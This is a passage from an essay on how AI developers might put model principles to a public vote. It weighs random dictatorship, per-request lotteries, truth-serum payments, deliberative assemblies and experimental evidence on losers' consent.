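Saunders accepts that a society may want to exclude some minorities, such as the Ku Klux Klan, because their policies are unjust rather than because they are minorities. Organisers could apply this by ruling out certain principles before they collect any reports. Participants would still have no reason to name any permitted list other than the one they like best. If staff instead threw out a drawn report because they found it extreme, participants would start guessing what the staff would tolerate.

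Limits fixed in advance work well for the reservoir case, which almost nobody disputes. They help much less with questions such as whether an assistant may give a terminally ill adult information about ending their life. Each side may think the other's position unjust, so whoever sets the limits has decided the question before the vote.

### One draw for the document, or one for every answer

A developer could also train a model to give each answer as often as participants chose it, which amounts to a fresh draw for every request. If the model receives a million requests for help with poisoning reservoirs, a single draw for all of them creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it helps with every one. With a fresh draw for each request, it would help with about 1,000. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, so someone who cares only about that number has no reason to prefer either method.

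A single draw produces a document that people can read, criticise and compare with the model's behaviour. With fresh draws, a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model was following the vote shares, had a fault or was discriminating against them, and no one can give them a reason related to their request.

Drawing lots also seems fairest when there isn't enough of something to go round. If two patients need the same kidney, one must go without, and a coin toss treats them equally. But a developer doesn't have to warn one climber and not the next, since both could get the same answer. Under a lottery, they may get different answers because voters disagreed, possibly without either having voted.

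Fresh draws do, however, spare minorities from complete defeat. One compromise would be to draw a different participant for each broad subject, such as privacy or physical risk, and publish the resulting document. Minorities would get several chances to be drawn, and users would get consistent treatment. Participants would still have no reason to misreport, as long as their views on one subject didn't depend on the result in another.

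### How people react to lotteries

*The Effect of Voting Procedures on the Acceptance of Redistributive Taxation* (Tepe and Lutz, 2017) reports an experiment in which 180 people in Hamburg earned money by doing a counting task. In groups of five, they then chose a tax that would share out some or all of their earnings equally. Some groups decided by majority, some by unanimity, and some by drawing one member's vote at random. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with their group's choice from 0 to 10.

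Tepe and Lutz expected the draw to do worst. By their estimates, it did about as well as majority voting, and both did worse than unanimity among the losers:

| | Majority vote, compared with unanimity | Random draw, compared with unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| People who got the tax rate they wanted | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| People who wanted a lower rate | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| People who wanted a higher rate | −1.4 | −1.2 |

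(The differences in the first row are small enough to be chance.)

Unanimity had some advantages in this experiment that it wouldn't have in a public consultation. Groups under unanimity most often voted for a tax of 30 per cent, while people facing the draw mostly voted for 0 or 100, so losers under unanimity had often lost less. The estimates adjust for the money they lost but not for how far the rate was from the one they wanted. Groups that failed to agree also forfeited half their earnings for the stage, which gave members a strong reason to settle.

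The result is fairly encouraging for the draw, especially since members of the groups that used it could not exchange proposals beforehand, whereas members of the other groups could. The choice of procedure also did not affect how hard people worked afterwards. But Tepe and Lutz kept the phrase "random dictator" out of the experiment because of its negative connotation. Organisers of a consultation would no doubt avoid the phrase too, but newspapers might use it.

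The way organisers carry out a draw can also affect how fair people think it is. Eliaz and Rubinstein, in *On the Fairness of Random Procedures*, asked 677 people who had studied game theory to compare two ways of choosing an exam date. In one, the class draws a student, who then chooses the date. In the other, every student writes down a date and the class draws one of the notes. The odds are identical, but 52 per cent thought the second way was fairer and only 5 per cent thought the first was. The rest saw no difference. Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that people like everyone to take part and dislike leaving the responsibility to one person.

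Random dictatorship is the version people prefer, because it collects everybody's report before the draw. In another question, 56 per cent thought that counting committee members' votes on a dismissal in private was fairer to the members than opening the votes one by one. The second method makes the member who completes the majority look responsible. Organisers would therefore do better not to name the person they draw. They could publish all the reports without names and hold the draw in public so that anyone could check it, but then nobody could ask the author of the chosen report to explain it.

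These answers compare one lottery with another, whereas *Rituals of reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2025) tested whether people want an open lottery at all. Participants chose whether to give a reward to half of them by lottery or by an equally unpredictable procedure that didn't look like a lottery. The second of the two experiments, run in August 2023, had a representative sample of 600 US residents. In that experiment, according to the accompanying *Data Analysis for the Paper*, 227 people preferred rock-paper-scissors and 64 preferred the lottery. The lottery also lost to a procedure labelled "Time", by 160 to 126, though it had beaten "Time" by 233 to 179 in the first experiment.

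So the aversion to lotteries depends a good deal on the alternative, and the published paper finds it strongest when the alternative resembles a contest of merit. An earlier abstract of *Rituals of Reason* notes that criticism of lotteries has blocked many schemes for allocating goods such as school places, even where the lottery only broke ties. People may object even more to a lottery over moral principles, because they expect someone to have a reason for a principle.

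People also become keener on majority voting after they talk. Harms, Landwehr and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural Preferences, Self-Interest, and Communication*, let 162 students in groups of three choose whether a majority vote or a randomly drawn decider would settle whether to share the group's money equally. People in the minority do better with the random decider, and only about 20 per cent of them chose the majority vote when they knew how much everyone had. When the group could also chat, 62 per cent did.

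Harms and colleagues think that discussion promotes support for majority voting even among people who lose by it. The two people who stood to gain may also have talked the third into it. Either way, participants who discuss which procedure to use will probably choose a majority vote, and many of the people the lottery is supposed to protect will agree to it.

### Paying people for their opinions

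Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum don't change how votes are counted, so everyone can still have an equal say. The main difficulty is that participants can't check what the organisers are doing. Researchers have usually withheld the truth serum's formula from participants. Publishing it would help the few who are comfortable with logarithms, but it would also help campaigns look for lies that would benefit them.

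Paying participants is not objectionable in itself, but the truth serum pays different amounts for different answers, whereas a juror gets the same fee for either verdict. In the example where 60 per cent approve of a principle, an honest disapprover scores 0.69 more than an honest approver, or $6.90 at $10 a point. If the principle then fails, its supporters can say that the organisers paid people to oppose it. The organisers can correctly reply that nobody knew in advance which answer would earn more, but this will not persuade many people on the losing side.

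The same bonus is also worth more to a poor participant than to a rich one, so it puts more pressure on the poor participant. The truth serum also rewards good guesses about what others think, so participants are partly answering a question about what is popular instead of what is right.

No experiment seems to have tested whether losers accept a vote that came with such payments. The objections might matter little if the sums are small and the vote isn't close.

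### Letting a score overrule the majority

Organisers could go further and adopt the surprisingly popular answer, the one with more support than people predicted, even when the majority opposes it. They might then have to tell the 60 per cent who approve of a principle that it was rejected because people had expected 73 per cent to approve. On a question of value, falling short of a prediction is not a reason to reject a principle.

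Some other ways of overriding a majority are easier to defend. People know about a two-thirds threshold in advance, for example, and can see that it protects those who would otherwise be outvoted. On a question of fact, the score may indicate that a minority knows something without revealing what it is. The organisers could ask the minority for its evidence and then hold the vote again, which would give the majority a reason it can examine.

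Organisers would have to announce such a second vote beforehand and apply the same rule to every question, because people seem to notice when somebody reopens a vote to change the answer. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) gave Swedish school classes about $290 each and had them decide whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. In one experiment, some classes voted, and the experimenters then sided with the losers and made the class vote again. This lowered pupils' willingness to accept the decision by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, while getting a result they didn't want lowered it by 0.249.

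### Who gets to discuss

Discussion does best by the standard that lotteries and payments fail, because people who lose have at least heard the arguments against their position. But this is true only for those who take part. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Collective Decisions* that in-person meetings often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a country with 50 million adults, each adult has about a 1 in 333,000 chance of a seat in an assembly of 150.

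Choosing members by lot is at least familiar from juries. Amar writes that American officials used to handpick jurors of good standing, which left out many women and many poor, nonwhite, young and old people. By 1977, 33 states and the District of Columbia drew their jury pools at random. Jurors then have to talk and agree, so no single person drawn by lot decides the case.

People who don't take part in a deliberation learn only what its members came to think. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the argument for deliberative polls is counterfactual, because the result shows what the public would think if it were better informed and had discussed the matter. Someone who wasn't there can reasonably reply that they don't hold that view. To persuade them, the organisers must publish the arguments as well as the verdict.

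In face-to-face discussion, confident and practised speakers have more influence, and giving everyone one vote at the end does not undo this, because the speakers have already changed how others will vote. Even people who take part alone on a screen can feel the difference between speaking and only voting. In the study by Fulay and colleagues, some participants gave a long interview and others only voted. One who only voted said that being able to speak "gave meat to their vote".

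Moderators can draw out quieter people, but they also choose which experts to invite, when to move on and how to sum up. Software that summarises opinions makes some of these choices instead. Revel and Pénigaud explain that every such method relies on an assumption about what makes a result representative. An opinion poll, for example, depends on a small sample resembling the public, while Polis identifies agreement between people who otherwise differ. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to state these assumptions openly, so that people can judge them and, where it matters, consent to them. Even then, participants can't check a language model's summary against thousands of conversations they never saw.

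### Does a fair procedure make losing easier?

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept its result. Researchers have long argued that people accept unwelcome decisions if they think the procedure was fair. Esaiasson and colleagues tested this in 27 experiments. In most of them, people read about a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. The researchers varied who had made the decision (citizens, elected politicians or experts) and whether it went the way the reader wanted.

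The result mattered more than the procedure in all 27 experiments. On the scale from 0 to 1, getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.33 on average, and the supposedly better procedure raised it by 0.04. In a further experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults, about a local ban on begging, getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.42, and holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council raised it by 0.02. On the seven-point scale participants used, those effects are about two and a half points and a tenth of a point.

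In 25 of the 27 experiments, losers also thought the procedure itself was less fair. Participants' answers when asked afterwards whether a consultation was fair therefore partly reflect whether they won.

In an experiment with 183 pupils, choosing representatives by lot rather than by election had no significant effect on how fair the pupils found the process or, overall, on how willing they were to accept the decision. This is reassuring for assemblies whose members are drawn by lot. It is weaker evidence about letting one ballot decide, which none of the experiments tried.

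If winning matters this much, we can estimate by counting losers how much the draw would reduce acceptance. Suppose 90 per cent of a group want one answer to a yes-or-no question. A majority vote disappoints 10 per cent of the group, while random dictatorship disappoints an expected 18 per cent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90). For any split, the draw adds at most 12.5 percentage points to the expected share of losers. With an effect of 0.33, average acceptance would then fall by at most about 0.04, which is small. But one time in ten, the draw would choose the minority's answer, and 90 per cent of this group would have to accept a decision they had opposed.

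The estimate also assumes that people object to the draw only because they lose. Esaiasson and colleagues mostly compared procedures that Swedes already consider normal, so a random ballot or an undisclosed formula might provoke more resistance. The researchers add that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many decisions, which experiments on single decisions can't detect.

### An AI tool for people who lost

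Fulay and colleagues tried to make losing a vote easier to accept by letting people hear from those on the other side. They asked 181 US residents to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display that arranged the interviewees by their predicted support for the proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences. Every participant then saw a decision that went against their vote.

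People who saw the display trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and better understood how it was made, by 0.77. They were also more willing to comply with it, by 0.34, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.06). Their support for the policies did not measurably change. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but had little effect on most other measures.

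These gains look large partly because the comparison group saw only the proposal and the decision. Some of those people found the process hollow or doubted that the other voters existed. The display also did much less for people who had given an interview, raising their trust by only about 0.18 in the study's estimates. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. Participants in a real consultation on AI principles would probably be invested too, so the smaller figure is the better guide.

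The study also shows why acceptance differs from legitimacy. The researchers fixed the results in advance and chose which people to display so that the average support matched. One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real", but hearing their own recording played back reassured them. The suspicion was justified even though the recordings were genuine, because the results had been fixed. This was a sensible way to study losing, since it ensured that everybody lost. But a developer could use the same display to win trust for a decision it had already made.

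In interviews afterwards, participants asked to see who had voted and how, to read why a proposal had failed, and to have someone credible vouch for the process, all of which would make such a deception harder. One participant said it was "not a reason" that a majority had supported the decision.

### Compared with a plain vote, or with no vote

A majority vote also loses legitimacy if people can manipulate it. Someone who voted honestly on (a), that adults may judge their own risks, and lost to people who lied has a fair complaint. But everybody understands a count, anyone can repeat it if the organisers publish the ballots, and in a large consultation few people gain by lying. Most participants would probably accept this flaw more readily than learning that one person in 1,000 had settled the matter, or that the organisers had paid people by a secret formula.

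Where manipulation is a real danger, organisers can often avoid it with less loss of legitimacy by changing what they ask, for instance by holding a final majority vote between two complete drafts. Payments harm legitimacy least in a preliminary survey that only informs the people who write those drafts, and drawing lots harms it least when used to choose who sits on the panel that discusses the drafts.

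The company could instead write the principles alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI largely do now. The public then has no guaranteed say, let alone an equal one. Consulting outside experts improves the text, but the company still chooses whom to hear, which was also the weakness of the old handpicked juries.

A company that writes its own principles is, however, easier to hold accountable than one that uses any of the remedies. Critics know whom to blame, and the company can correct a mistake the same week. After a public vote, a developer can say that the public chose the principles, and after a random draw it can blame chance. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI-made summaries of public opinion to justify decisions already made, and votes carry the same risk. The developer chose the questions and released the model, so it should answer for the result whichever procedure it uses.

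However, a company answers mainly to its customers, its owners and the governments that regulate it. A climber in Kenya who uses a free version of the assistant has little influence over any of them. The company's principles could be defended on the grounds that, if the Swedish results carry over, people who like them will mostly accept them whoever wrote them, and a vote would not win over many of those who dislike them, but the same defence could be made of any popular decree.

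Unlike a company's decision, a vote gives the losers the prospect of winning next time, but only if another vote is held. If a developer set a date for the next vote and agreed not to rewrite the principles before then except in an emergency, the losers would have a better reason to accept the result than a change of voting rule could give them.
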